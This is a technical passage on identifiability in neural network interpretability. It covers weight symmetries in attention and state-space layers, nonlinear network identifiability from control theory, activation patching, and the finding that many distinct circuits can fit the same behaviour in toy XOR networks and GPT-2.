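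For a single attention head, $d+1$ inputs are enough to determine the value-output and query-key products. The first $d$ inputs have one token each, so all the attention weight falls on that token and the outputs determine the value-output product. One longer input then reveals the attention weights, and the logarithms of their ratios give the query-key product. For a stack of attention layers with $h$ heads each, Sarangi and colleagues need $d(2h+1)+1$ specially chosen inputs, regardless of the number of layers. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, that is 19,201 inputs. This result does not cover MLP blocks or normalisation of the residual stream.

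The table compares the conditions of these theorems with GPT-2 small.

| Condition | Where it matters | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Head dimension no larger than the stream | Symmetries of one attention layer | Met: 64 against 768 |
| Full-rank products in every head | Symmetries of one attention layer | Unknown without checking the weights; holds for random weights |
| Distinct query-key products within a layer | Symmetries of one attention layer | Unknown without checking the weights; holds for random weights |
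| One head per layer | Konda | Failed: 12 heads |
| No residual connections | Konda | Failed |
| No MLP blocks or stream normalisation | Konda; recorded attention stacks in Sarangi and colleagues | Failed |
| No causal mask | Konda | Failed |
| Arbitrary real-valued inputs | All of the theorems | Failed for text; met if the experimenter injects vectors into a layer |
| Analytic operations throughout | The $2q+1$ result | Met |
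| Invertible activation function | Recorded MLP layers in Sarangi and colleagues | Failed: GELU falls before it rises |
| Exact outputs | All of the theorems | Failed: finite precision |

If a model doesn't meet a theorem's conditions, the theorem does not apply, but uniqueness may still hold. Some failed conditions are also easy to work around. For instance, GELU is not invertible, but a researcher who records the values just before the activation function can solve the linear equations directly.

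### State-space layers

State-space layers are an alternative to attention for carrying information along a sequence. Each layer keeps a hidden state $h_t$ and updates it at every token:

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t+Dx_t.$$

This is the linear system from control theory in discrete time, with an extra term $D$ that passes the input directly to the output. As before, an invertible change of state coordinates $P$ leaves the outputs unchanged. In a minimal system, no other change to the parameters does, so *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (2023) treats recovering the system up to such a change as a reasonable goal.

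The term $D$ survives any change of coordinates, and so does $CA^kB$, the effect of an input on the output $k$ steps after it enters the state. With one input and one output, and $n$ distinct eigenvalues $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of $A$, this effect is

$$CA^kB=\sum_{i=1}^n g_i a_i^k.$$

Behaviour thus determines a set of decay rates $a_i$ and the strength $g_i$ of each, if no strength is zero. A researcher can meaningfully report that a layer has a memory that fades by 10% per token, but not that the fifth state variable stores a particular fact, because another choice of $P$ would spread that fact over all of them.

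Many state-space layers require $A$ to be diagonal, which removes most of this freedom. Each state variable then has its own decay rate and a strength $g_i=c_ib_i$, where $b_i$ and $c_i$ are its input and output weights. If the rates are distinct, we can only reorder the variables and rescale them, for example by replacing $b_i=2$ and $c_i=3$ with $b_i=6$ and $c_i=1$. With 16 state variables, a general system has 288 numbers in $A$, $B$ and $C$ and 256 free dimensions, while a diagonal system has 48 numbers and 16 free dimensions. Behaviour determines 32 quantities in both cases, but in the diagonal system each state variable can be identified by its decay rate. If two variables have the same decay rate, behaviour determines only the sum of their strengths.

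In practice, a layer of this kind runs a separate system on each coordinate of its input, or channel, as *MambaSL* (2026) explains. Mamba, a widely used design, also lets the system change with the text. In the notation of *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), $A$ is diagonal, with separate values for each channel $e$, while $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ depend on the current input. If $B_s=W_Bx_s$ and $C_t=W_Cx_t$, then the input at position $s$ affects the output of channel $e$ at a later position $t$ by

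$$\Delta_{s,e}\,x_{s,e}\;\cdot\;x_t^\top W_C^\top\, \Lambda_e(s,t)\, W_B x_s,$$

where $\Lambda_e(s,t)$ is a diagonal matrix that holds how much each state variable has decayed between the two positions.

The second factor has the same form as an attention score with rotary encoding, except that decay replaces the rotation. $W_C$ acts as the query matrix and $W_B$ as the key matrix. A change of coordinates has to commute with the decay. If the decay rates differ, we can only reorder the state variables or multiply a row of $W_B$ by a number and divide the matching row of $W_C$ by the same number. All the channels share $W_B$ and $W_C$, so a layer with $N$ state variables per channel has $N$ free scales in total. A fixed diagonal system with its own $B$ and $C$ in each channel has $N$ free scales per channel.

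Making the step size depend on the input removes another symmetry. In a fixed system, we can double $\Delta$ and halve $A$ and $B$ without changing the output, since only the products $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ matter. Mamba computes $\Delta$ as $\log(1+e^z)$, where $z$ depends linearly on the input, and no change to the weights that determine $z$ will double $\Delta$ for every input. These arguments cover only the symmetries visible in the equations and don't prove that there are no others.

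The answer also depends on the version of Mamba. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) describes a general layer that, with suitable parameters, exactly reproduces Mamba 1, Mamba 2 and the single-input, single-output form of Mamba 3. In the Mamba 3 setting, half of the state variables rotate in pairs. Any change of coordinates for those variables must commute with the rotations, so it can at most rotate and rescale each pair. The smallest identifiable unit among them is therefore the pair.

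## If every component can be excited and measured, are its functions fixed?

Uniqueness theorems about weights assume that the formulas around the weights are known. We can also treat whole components as unknown functions and ask whether experiments inside the network determine them. Control engineers call this problem network identifiability. They start from a known directed graph in which each node carries a signal and each edge (or, in some models, each node) applies an unknown function. The experimenter chooses which nodes to excite, by adding a signal, and which to measure. The network is identifiable if only one set of functions fits all the data those experiments could produce.

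An experimenter who can excite and measure every node can determine each node's output as a function of all its inputs together. She excites the nodes that feed it until they take the values she wants, then records the result. This works for any function, smooth or not. But if a node adds up contributions from several edges, she cannot tell from the data which edge a constant belongs to, so the separate edge functions are unique only if something rules out such constants. It is harder to say how much of this access she could give up, because that depends on whether the functions are linear and on how each node combines its inputs.

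### Two routes through three nodes

Suppose node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, and node 2 also feeds node 3. Write $u_i$ for the signal that the experimenter adds at node $i$, $y_i$ for the node's value, and $f_{ij}$ for the function on the edge from node $j$ to node $i$:

$$y_1=u_1,\qquad y_2=u_2+f_{21}(y_1),\qquad y_3=u_3+f_{31}(y_1)+f_{32}(y_2).$$

She excites all three nodes but measures only node 3. Let the true functions be $f_{21}(x)=2x$, $f_{31}(x)=3x$ and $f_{32}(z)=z$. Then

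$$y_3=u_3+3u_1+(u_2+2u_1)=u_3+u_2+5u_1.$$

The coefficient of $u_2$ gives $f_{32}$. The other two functions are not determined, because the data give only the combined contribution of the two routes from node 1, which is $5u_1$. The functions $f_{21}(x)=4x$ and $f_{31}(x)=x$ would fit equally well. Choosing different signals would not help, because a linear network's response to several signals is the sum of its responses to each one.

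Now change one edge, so that $f_{32}(z)=z^2$:

$$y_3=u_3+3u_1+(u_2+2u_1)^2=u_3+3u_1+u_2^2+4u_1u_2+4u_1^2.$$

With $u_1$ and $u_3$ at zero, the experimenter measures $u_2^2$, which gives $f_{32}$. Node 3 therefore squares $u_2+f_{21}(u_1)$, which produces the cross term $2u_2f_{21}(u_1)$. The measured cross term is $4u_1u_2$, so $f_{21}(u_1)=2u_1$. Subtracting the square $(u_2+2u_1)^2$ from the output leaves $3u_1$ for the direct route, $f_{31}$. She did not have to assume that $f_{21}$ or $f_{31}$ was linear.

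She had to excite node 2. If $u_2$ were always zero, she would see only $3u_1+4u_1^2$, and $f_{21}(x)=x$ with $f_{31}(x)=3x+3x^2$ would produce the same output.

### Linear networks

Hendrickx, Gevers and Bazanella (2018), in *Identifiability of dynamical networks with partial node measurements*, solved the linear problem for the case where the experimenter excites every node. Collect the edges' transfer functions in a matrix $G$. The matrix

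$$T=(I-G)^{-1}$$

then gives the total effect of exciting one node on another, summed over all routes. Measuring a node reveals one row of $T$, and the task is to recover $G$ from the rows she has.

By their theorem, the network is identifiable for almost all transfer functions if and only if, for every node, there are vertex-disjoint paths from all of its out-neighbours (the nodes it feeds) to measured nodes. Paths are vertex-disjoint if no two of them share a node. A measured out-neighbour counts as a path of length zero.

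In the three-node graph, node 1 has two out-neighbours, so it needs two disjoint paths to measured nodes. If only node 3 is measured, both paths have to end there, so they aren't disjoint. Also measuring node 2 satisfies the condition. Each outgoing edge adds an unknown, and the experimenter needs as many independent mixtures of these unknowns as there are outgoing edges.

A larger example shows why the theorem says "almost all". Node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, each of which feeds both node 4 and node 5. Measuring nodes 4 and 5 gives the four later edges directly, and two equations for the first two:

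$$G_{42}G_{21}+G_{43}G_{31}=T_{41},\qquad G_{52}G_{21}+G_{53}G_{31}=T_{51}.$$

These equations have a unique solution unless $G_{42}G_{53}=G_{52}G_{43}$. In that case, nodes 4 and 5 receive the signals from nodes 2 and 3 in the same proportions, so the second sensor adds no information about nodes 2 and 3.

The theorem also implies that the experimenter must measure every sink, meaning every node with no outgoing edge, because nothing else responds to the edges that lead into it. She needs at least as many sensors as the largest number of edges leaving any one node. Measuring the sinks is enough in a tree, and measuring any one node is enough in a single loop. In any network, measuring all nodes but one is enough if the one left out is a node with the most outgoing edges.

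All of this assumes that the wiring is known. If any of $L$ nodes might feed any other, there are $L(L-1)$ unknown edges, and each measured node gives at most $L$ equations, so the experimenter must measure at least $L-1$ nodes. In *Allocation of Excitation Signals for Generic Identifiability of Linear Dynamic Networks*, Cheng, Shi and Van den Hof (2019) consider the reverse problem, in which the experimenter measures every node and chooses which to excite. Their algorithm divides the graph into as few tree-like pieces as possible and excites the root of each.

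### Nonlinear edges

Nonlinearity makes the problem easier. *Nonlinear network identifiability* (Vizuete and Hendrickx, 2023) illustrates this with a diamond-shaped graph in which node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, and both feed node 4. In the paper's model, a signal takes one time step to cross each edge. In the three-node graph, that delay alone would separate the direct route from the longer one. The diamond's two routes are equally long, so the signals from node 1 reach node 4 at the same time.

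If the diamond's last two edges are linear with slopes $a_1$ and $a_2$, a sensor at node 4 measures only the sum $a_1f_{21}(u_1)+a_2f_{31}(u_1)$. Replacing $f_{21}$ by $(a_2/a_1)f_{31}$ and $f_{31}$ by $(a_1/a_2)f_{21}$ swaps the two terms without changing the output. If none of the edges is linear, measuring node 4 alone determines all four functions.

Vizuete and Hendrickx (2024), in *Nonlinear Network Identifiability with Full Excitations*, proved the general result for graphs without cycles. It has three assumptions:

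- each node adds up its inputs, after each edge has applied its own function;
- the experimenter excites every node;
- every edge function is twice continuously differentiable, is zero at zero, and is not purely linear.

Measuring all the sinks is then necessary and sufficient, and the number of edges leaving a node no longer matters. In their example, pipes whose flow saturates connect four water tanks as in the diamond. Measuring the outflow of the last tank is enough to determine how every pipe behaves.

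The proof works backwards from a sink. Because the graph has no cycles, at least one of the nodes feeding the sink reaches it only through its direct edge. Let $f$ be the function on that edge, and $u$ the signal that the experimenter adds at that node. With all other signals at zero, varying $u$ traces out $f$. Now let the other signals vary too, and let $g$ be what the node receives from earlier nodes. The sink shows $f(u+g)$ plus terms that do not involve $u$. If some other $\tilde g$ fitted the data, differentiating with respect to $u$ would remove those extra terms and leave

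$$f'(u+g)=f'(u+\tilde g)\quad\text{for every } u.$$

So $f'$ would be periodic with period $\tilde g-g$. This difference is zero when all the signals are zero, and it varies continuously, so $f'$ would also have every smaller period. Only a constant function does, and then $f$ would be linear. Hence $\tilde g=g$, and the experimenter knows what the node receives without needing a sensor there. She can then set that node aside and apply the same argument to the rest.

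In the three-node graph, this argument requires only the edge out of node 2 to be nonlinear, which is why $f_{21}$ and $f_{31}$ could be straight lines. The theorem also excludes ReLU because of its corner, but a corner can be enough to determine $f_{21}$. If $f_{32}(z)=\max\{0,z\}$, the output starts to rise at $u_2=-f_{21}(u_1)$, so finding that point for each $u_1$ gives $f_{21}$.

The condition $f(0)=0$ is harder to drop. If a node has two inputs, one can add a constant $\gamma$ to one edge function and subtract it from the other. Every node keeps the same value, so even a sensor at every node would not reveal the change. Vizuete and Hendrickx therefore describe each function by how it departs from its resting value. If every node has at most one input, constants are less of a problem, because adding $\gamma$ on one edge and removing it on the next changes the value of the node between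 them, which a sensor there would detect. In such graphs the experimenter has to measure every node except the source, the node with no incoming edges.

### Fewer excited nodes

Exciting every node is often impractical. Vizuete and Hendrickx (2024), in *Nonlinear identifiability of directed acyclic graphs with partial excitation and measurement*, study networks in which the experimenter excites only some nodes. They keep the additive model and assume that each edge function is nonlinear and takes every real value. To identify the functions, the experimenter must then excite every source, measure every sink, and either excite or measure each node in between. If a node is neither excited nor measured, one can double all the functions leading into it and halve the input to the functions leading out of it without changing the data. Vanelli and Hendrickx did not need to excite or measure nodes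 in the middle of a network because they assumed that the activation functions were known, which rules out this rescaling for almost all activation functions.

In a tree these requirements are also sufficient, but in other graphs they may not be. If the diamond has $x^3$ on every edge and only node 1 is excited, nodes 2 and 3 both carry $u_1^3$ and node 4 carries $2u_1^9$. The functions on the two edges into node 4 could each be $x^3$, or they could be $1.5x^3$ and $0.5x^3$. Measuring every node does not distinguish these cases, because nodes 2 and 3 always carry the same signal unless node 2 is excited as well.

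By contrast, an extra sensor at a node she already excites never affects identifiability in this model. Vizuete and Hendrickx proved that once she has met the basic requirements, the network is identifiable with her chosen sensors if and only if it would be identifiable with sensors at every node.

That holds for perfect data. Anantharaman, Vizuete and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of Nonlinear Acyclic Networks in Continuous Time from Nonzero Initial Conditions*, extended the result about sinks to differential equations and developed algorithms to estimate the functions. They warn that in a large network it is hard to identify all the functions accurately from only a few measured nodes. One reason can be seen in the three-node graph. If $f_{32}(z)=z+0.001z^2$, the cross term shrinks to $0.004u_1u_2$, while the main term is $5u_1$. Noise larger than the cross term would hide it and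 leave the experimenter with the same ambiguity as in the linear case.

### Nodes that mix their inputs

An additive node cannot multiply one input by another. Vizuete and Hendrickx (2025), in *Path-Based Conditions for the Identifiability of Non-additive Nonlinear Networks with Full Measurements*, therefore let each node apply an arbitrary function to all its inputs together:

$$y_i=u_i+\Phi_i(y_1,\dots,y_m).$$

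The experimenter now measures every node and must choose which ones to excite. If the graph has no cycles and the functions are analytic, the network is provably generically identifiable if, for every node, vertex-disjoint paths run from excited nodes to all the nodes that feed it. A feeding node that she excites directly needs no further path.

Disjoint paths let her vary a node's inputs independently. The inputs then fill a whole region, and an analytic function known on a region is known everywhere. Suppose instead that she excites only node 1 of the three-node graph, so that $y_2$ is always $2y_1$. If she measures $2u_1^2$ at node 3, then $\Phi_3$ could be $y_1y_2$, $2y_1^2$ or $y_2^2/2$. She could tell these apart by raising $y_2$ while holding $y_1$ fixed, because the first would grow in proportion to $y_2$, the second would not change, and the third would grow in proportion to $y_2^2$.

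For polynomial functions, Vizuete and Hendrickx also proved that the network is unidentifiable without such paths, provided that the alternative functions may depend on more of the past signals than the true ones do. With other functions, a network can be identifiable without these paths. In one of their examples, a single excited source feeds two nodes that compute $e^{qu}$ and $e^{u}$, with $q$ irrational, and both of these feed a fourth node. The fourth node's inputs always lie on one curve, but its function is still unique because the only power series in the two inputs that vanishes along that curve is the one whose coefficients are all zero. This uniqueness holds only because the alternatives must be analytic, since a function that was merely continuous could match the true one on the curve and differ elsewhere.

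Constants cause no ambiguity in this model, because each node has a single function and no constant can be shifted between edges. But an additive network can sometimes be identified with fewer excited nodes. Suppose a node has three inputs, which depend on $u_1$ alone, on $u_2$ alone, and on both. If the node is additive, only the third input can produce products of $u_1$ and $u_2$, and those products help to identify the function applied to that input. Two excited sources are then enough to identify all three unknown functions. If the node can mix its inputs, it could produce such products itself, and two sources are too few.

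### Caching and patching in a transformer

In a transformer, the known graph is the model's computation graph. A researcher measures a node by saving its activation during a run (caching) and excites it by patching. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, make the link between patching and excitation explicit by writing a patch to the residual stream as a source term added at one layer and token position. This term equals the new value minus the old one.

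But replacing a node's value is more powerful than adding a signal to it, because replacement fixes the node regardless of what arrives from upstream, and so cuts its incoming edges. If we hold node 2 at zero in the linear three-node example, the value at node 3 is $3u_1$, the contribution of the direct route alone. An engineer who can only add signals would have to measure node 2 and cancel whatever arrived there. Vizuete and Hendrickx remark that identifying a network is hard when one cannot disconnect parts of it, but an interpretability researcher can disconnect any part.

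The size of an added signal matters too. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez added vectors of varying size to the residual stream of GPT-2-style models completing sentences about capital cities, and measured how much the difference between two answers' logits changed. For small vectors, the change was roughly proportional to the vector's size, and the effects of two vectors roughly added up. Neither held for larger vectors. If she stays within the linear range around one prompt and measures only the output, she gets a total over all routes, like the $5u_1$ above. To see cross terms, she has to use larger signals or repeat a small one while the other inputs take different values.

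The theorem about sinks does not carry over to the residual stream, even though components add their outputs to it much as in the additive model. The theorem requires a nonlinear function on each edge before the sum, whereas the stream adds first and later blocks apply their nonlinear functions to the total. Suppose two heads in the same layer write $a$ and $b$, so that everything downstream depends on $a+b$. If the first head wrote $a+g$ and the second $b-g$, where $g$ is any function of the stream, the logits would be the same for every input and every added signal. Measuring only the logits therefore cannot show which head contributed what, but caching each head's output or replacing one of them can. The theorem also excludes purely linear edges such as the skip connections, although a researcher already knows what those do.

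Attention, MLP blocks and normalisation all mix their inputs. An attention score multiplies the vector at one position by the vector at another, much like $\Phi(a,b)=ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, patching either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who patches one input at a time could conclude that neither matters.

Normalisation couples every path that enters it. Suppose two components write $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ to a stream with two coordinates, and the next block divides the total by its length, 5, to get $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we delete the second component, the result is $(1,0)$. The first component's contribution has grown from 0.6 to 1, although its output has not changed. The edge from that component to the next block therefore has no function of its own, because what it passes on depends on everything else in the stream. Researchers can hold the scale at its original value, which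 makes the contributions additive up to that point, but they then study a slightly different network.

The theorem for nodes that mix their inputs covers these blocks if the researcher caches every node and the blocks are analytic, as GPT-2's are. This rules out ReLU. Each node in the theorem carries a single number, so each coordinate of the stream has to count as a node. The skip connections then supply the disjoint paths, since coordinate 17 of the embedding has a direct path to coordinate 17 at every later layer. For almost all analytic block functions, injecting arbitrary vectors at the embedding and recording the stream after each block would therefore be enough to determine the functions. It is unclear whether real transformers are among the exceptions, because their blocks apply the same weights at every position. Ordinary prompts do not meet the theorem's conditions, because tokens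 from a finite vocabulary cannot fill a region of input space.

A researcher who patches every input to a block directly does not need the theorem, and can also study blocks that use ReLU. But learning a function this way would be slow, since testing every combination of just two values for each of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small's residual stream would take $2^{768}$ runs. If she has the model's weights, she can read each block's function from them. Experiments are more useful for studying relations between distant parts of the network that no single block computes.

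### Values that no input produces

To vary a block's inputs independently, a researcher has to create combinations of values that the network may never produce by itself. In the three-node graph with $f_{32}(z)=z^2$, ordinary inputs enter at node 1 and leave $u_2$ at zero, so $y_2$ is always twice $y_1$. Some input gives $y_1=1$ and another gives $y_2=5$, but no ordinary input gives both. The cross term that separated the two routes came from such combinations.

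Caching activations cannot replace interventions. Recording all three nodes on ordinary inputs gives $y_2=2u_1$ and $y_3=3u_1+4u_1^2$. The functions $f_{31}(x)=3x$ and $f_{32}(z)=z^2$ fit these records, but so do $f_{31}(x)=3x+2x^2$ and $f_{32}(z)=z^2/2$. The two accounts differ only in what they imply would happen under an intervention. This difference matters for predicting the effect of editing node 2, but matters less for explaining the network's ordinary outputs. An unnatural patch can even make those outputs harder to explain correctly, since it may activate a pathway that stays dormant on every real input.

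### What the theorems take as given

Even if the experiments have determined all three functions, someone still has to decide which edges to keep, because a circuit is usually smaller than the network. Either route from node 1 to node 3 may be enough by itself if the task is only to get the sign of $y_3$ right for positive $u_1$, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the small network from earlier. The theorems can't be used to choose between these smaller graphs, because they apply to a fixed graph in which every edge is assumed to belong.

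The equations of network identifiability also leave open what a node's value means. An experiment can establish that node 2 carries twice the value of node 1. But whether that number represents a count of repeated names or the strength of a grammatical cue depends on how it relates to the text, which the equations don't describe.

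## If every weight is known, why can several circuits still fit?

A researcher who knows all of a network's weights still has to decide which parts of the network to call the circuit, and several choices may pass her tests.

### Two units that carry the same signal

The small network from earlier has two hidden units, $h_1=x$ and $h_2=5x$, which carry the same signal at different strengths. It answers "yes" when $h_1+h_2$ is positive. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. To score a circuit, the researcher keeps its units and overwrites the others, either with zero or with their values on another random input.

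| Units in the circuit | Circuit error, others set to zero | Circuit error, others resampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| $h_1$ | 0% | 45% |
| $h_2$ | 0% | 5% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Under zero ablation, three circuits are perfect. A simple minimality rule rejects any circuit that contains a smaller perfect one, which leaves $h_1$ alone and $h_2$ alone. A completeness rule keeps the pair instead. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same nodes from the circuit and from the network, then comparing the two. Removing $h_1$ empties the circuit made of $h_1$ alone, but the network still answers correctly through $h_2$.

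Wang and colleagues' minimality test is more lenient than the simple rule. A node passes if removing it makes a difference once certain other nodes of the circuit are gone. Since removing $h_1$ makes a difference once $h_2$ is gone, the pair passes both of their tests, and no other circuit does. Resampling also leaves only the pair, because a resampled unit pushes towards the answer for some other input. The same network can therefore have one, two or three acceptable circuits.

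The three circuits with zero error get the same test score, so they lie in the same fibre of the map from candidate circuits to test scores. More data cannot separate them because the score already covers every input. To single one out, the researcher has to change the test or narrow the set of candidates.

Redundancy can also lead a researcher to find no circuit at all. If either of two units can produce the answer alone, deleting one at a time never changes the answer, and she may conclude that neither unit matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that counterfactual interventions systematically miss simultaneous, similar causes.

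### Enumerating every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for explanations made of logic gates, using two strategies they see in interpretability research.

The "where-then-what" strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers listed the network's subgraphs, kept those with a circuit error of zero, and looked for every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

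"What-then-where" starts from an algorithm. For XOR, this could be "*a* or *b*, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The method then searches for a mapping from each of the algorithm's intermediate values, such as "*a* or *b*", to a group of neurons that represents it. A mapping is perfect if swapping a group's activations between two inputs always affects the output as the algorithm predicts, which is the test used in causal abstraction. A mapping is minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons.

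For one small XOR network, the first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second strategy found 159 perfect minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms, so at least one of the algorithms had 80 or more mappings.

As Méloux and colleagues widened their networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several Boolean functions at once reduced the number of explanations but generally still left more than one. The researchers also trained a larger network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They could search only part of that network, where they found 3,209 valid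 circuits.

### Which of these explanations disagree?

The 85 circuits may not all be competing explanations. If a circuit is perfect, adding an edge that never changes the answer gives another perfect circuit, so seven such edges would turn one circuit into 128. Nested circuits like these contain different edges but can describe the same route through the network.

Gate interpretations can multiply for equally minor reasons. Consider a network that computes XOR with

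$$h_1=\max\{0,a+b\},\qquad h_2=\max\{0,a+b-1\},\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

If we read any positive value as "true", $h_1$ is an OR gate, $h_2$ is an AND gate, and the output is "$h_1$ and not $h_2$". We could also swap the names "true" and "false" at either or both hidden units, which gives four descriptions of the same computation. No input makes $h_1$ false and $h_2$ true, so the output gate could be either "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" or "$h_1$ XOR $h_2$", which differ only in that case. With two possible output gates for each of the four descriptions, there are eight interpretations.

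The choice of names is harmless, but the choice of output gate is a real disagreement because the two gates give different results if someone forces $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1. The network then outputs −2, which means "false", so the first gate is right. An average such as 535.8 interpretations does not show how many differ only in their names, how many an intervention could rule out, and how many would remain.

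The minimal mappings are harder to dismiss, because requiring minimality removes the nested variants. Some may still be mirror images of each other, because if an algorithm treats two intermediate values alike, we can swap the groups of neurons that represent them. Even so, few networks have only one minimal mapping, and this is better evidence of ambiguity than the hundreds of thousands of circuit interpretations.

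XOR is also a very short test, with four possible inputs. That allows 16 possible patterns of answers, so a subgraph that answered at random would be perfect one time in 16. Each additional hidden neuron multiplies the number of subgraphs without making the test any longer, so chance alone would produce some of the growth in the number of perfect circuits as networks get wider. A test with hundreds of prompts is much harder to pass by luck, so the counts from Boolean networks are weak evidence of how many circuits a transformer has.

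*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports experiments on similar networks and also finds many more equivalent circuits in wider ones. On simpler tasks, the networks unexpectedly collapsed to a single causal pathway even as the number of redundant circuits increased.

### From nodes to edges

The 2026 series of posts "Which Circuit is it?" tries to choose between such circuits in an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each. Comparing outputs could not separate the two best candidates, even on inputs far outside the training range. Interventions on individual neurons favoured one of them, labelled #34, but only slightly.

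The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes a stronger set of tests. The experimenters divided the network into the circuit and its environment, meaning everything else, and transplanted activations between runs on different inputs. They first tested whether the circuit could restore the original answer in another run and whether corrupting it destroyed the answer. Several circuits scored perfectly. Circuit #34 clearly outperformed the others only when the experimenters applied the same two tests to the environment. Similarly, in the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, $h_1$ looks sufficient if one tests only $h_1$ and not what the rest of the network can do without it.

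Choosing #34 settled which neurons belonged to the circuit but left several possible sets of connections between them, all with the same scores. Some of these sets did not contain one another, so the tie did not come only from adding idle connections to a single smallest circuit.

Researchers who study language models often overlook this ambiguity because of how they score circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two scoring methods on 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. If a circuit contains one edge out of an attention head, source-level evaluation gives it the benefit of every edge out of that head, so two circuits with different edges but the same source nodes must receive the same score. Edge-level evaluation counts only the edges that the circuit lists. Source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage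 points.

### Redundancy and self-repair in language models

Large trained networks contain components that can stand in for one another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour for individual heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens, many later-layer heads had substitutes, but the repair was incomplete.

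Because of self-repair, the effect of ablating a component understates its contribution. But self-repair doesn't always mean the network has a second copy of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name, three "name mover" heads copy the name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after their removal to two negative heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier layers are about to copy. Once the copying stops, these heads suppress less. This reduced suppression would not be a complete circuit by itself. The backup heads compensate in a different way.

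Yavuz looked for interchangeable groups of neurons in three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and reaching it requires the intermediate fact that the main character is Simba. For each such question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate fact. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one.

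Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the correct answer by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results.

The neurons' effects were nearly additive, which helps explain the pattern. If each of 12 neurons could reduce the margin by 1, any four would overturn a margin of 3.5, and many of those sets of four would not overlap. A margin of 6.5 would take seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. In that case, whether the group appears unique depends on the threshold, even though the neurons do the same thing each time. The experiment also tested which neurons can change an answer, while a circuit is supposed to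 produce one.

### Two GPT-2 circuits with little in common

A more direct test is to search a language model for a second circuit that shares few edges with the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the same name task in GPT-2. Its method learns which edges to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

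One circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges used by at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

The circuits look more alike if we compare their nodes, since 64% of the nodes used by either circuit appear in both. However, each circuit uses around 70% of all the nodes, so we would expect an overlap of about 54% by chance. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the nodes, so, as with circuit #34, agreement about the nodes still leaves much of the circuit undetermined.

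Both circuits also passed a completeness test. When Chen and colleagues deleted either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This is puzzling because deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place.

Several circuits may fit because they share a few edges. Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits and isolated a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head, then to the output. Deleting any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but deleting all three reduced it to 31%. Any circuit that contains all three would therefore seem complete by this test, whatever else it left out. Wang and colleagues' version of the test is stricter because it compares the circuit with the network after many different deletions.

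The three-edge chain also worked by itself, choosing the right name 86.7% of the time. Its attention head is one of the two negative heads that *Copy Suppression* describes. In the isolated chain, the head receives no information for its queries and keys, so it should attend equally to every position. If it lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name appears, the repeated name's score drops more, leaving the other name with the higher score. This explanation is an inference from the head's known behavior. If it is correct, zero ablation has created a way of solving the task that the intact model doesn't use, since its heads do not normally attend equally to every position.

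The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, a program that tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output, and varied only the order in which it considered the heads within a layer. When ACDC replaced activations with those from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, 174 appeared in all of them. When it replaced activations with zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 of 6,951 appeared in every run.

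A stricter definition of the behaviour made the circuits more similar. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to favour the right name. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. Fewer circuits can meet the second standard, but more than one still did.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that circuits with little overlap must exist. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output. If there are more possible sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, two sets must give nearly the same output. This does not show that either set matches the full model, which they assume separately in the theorem.

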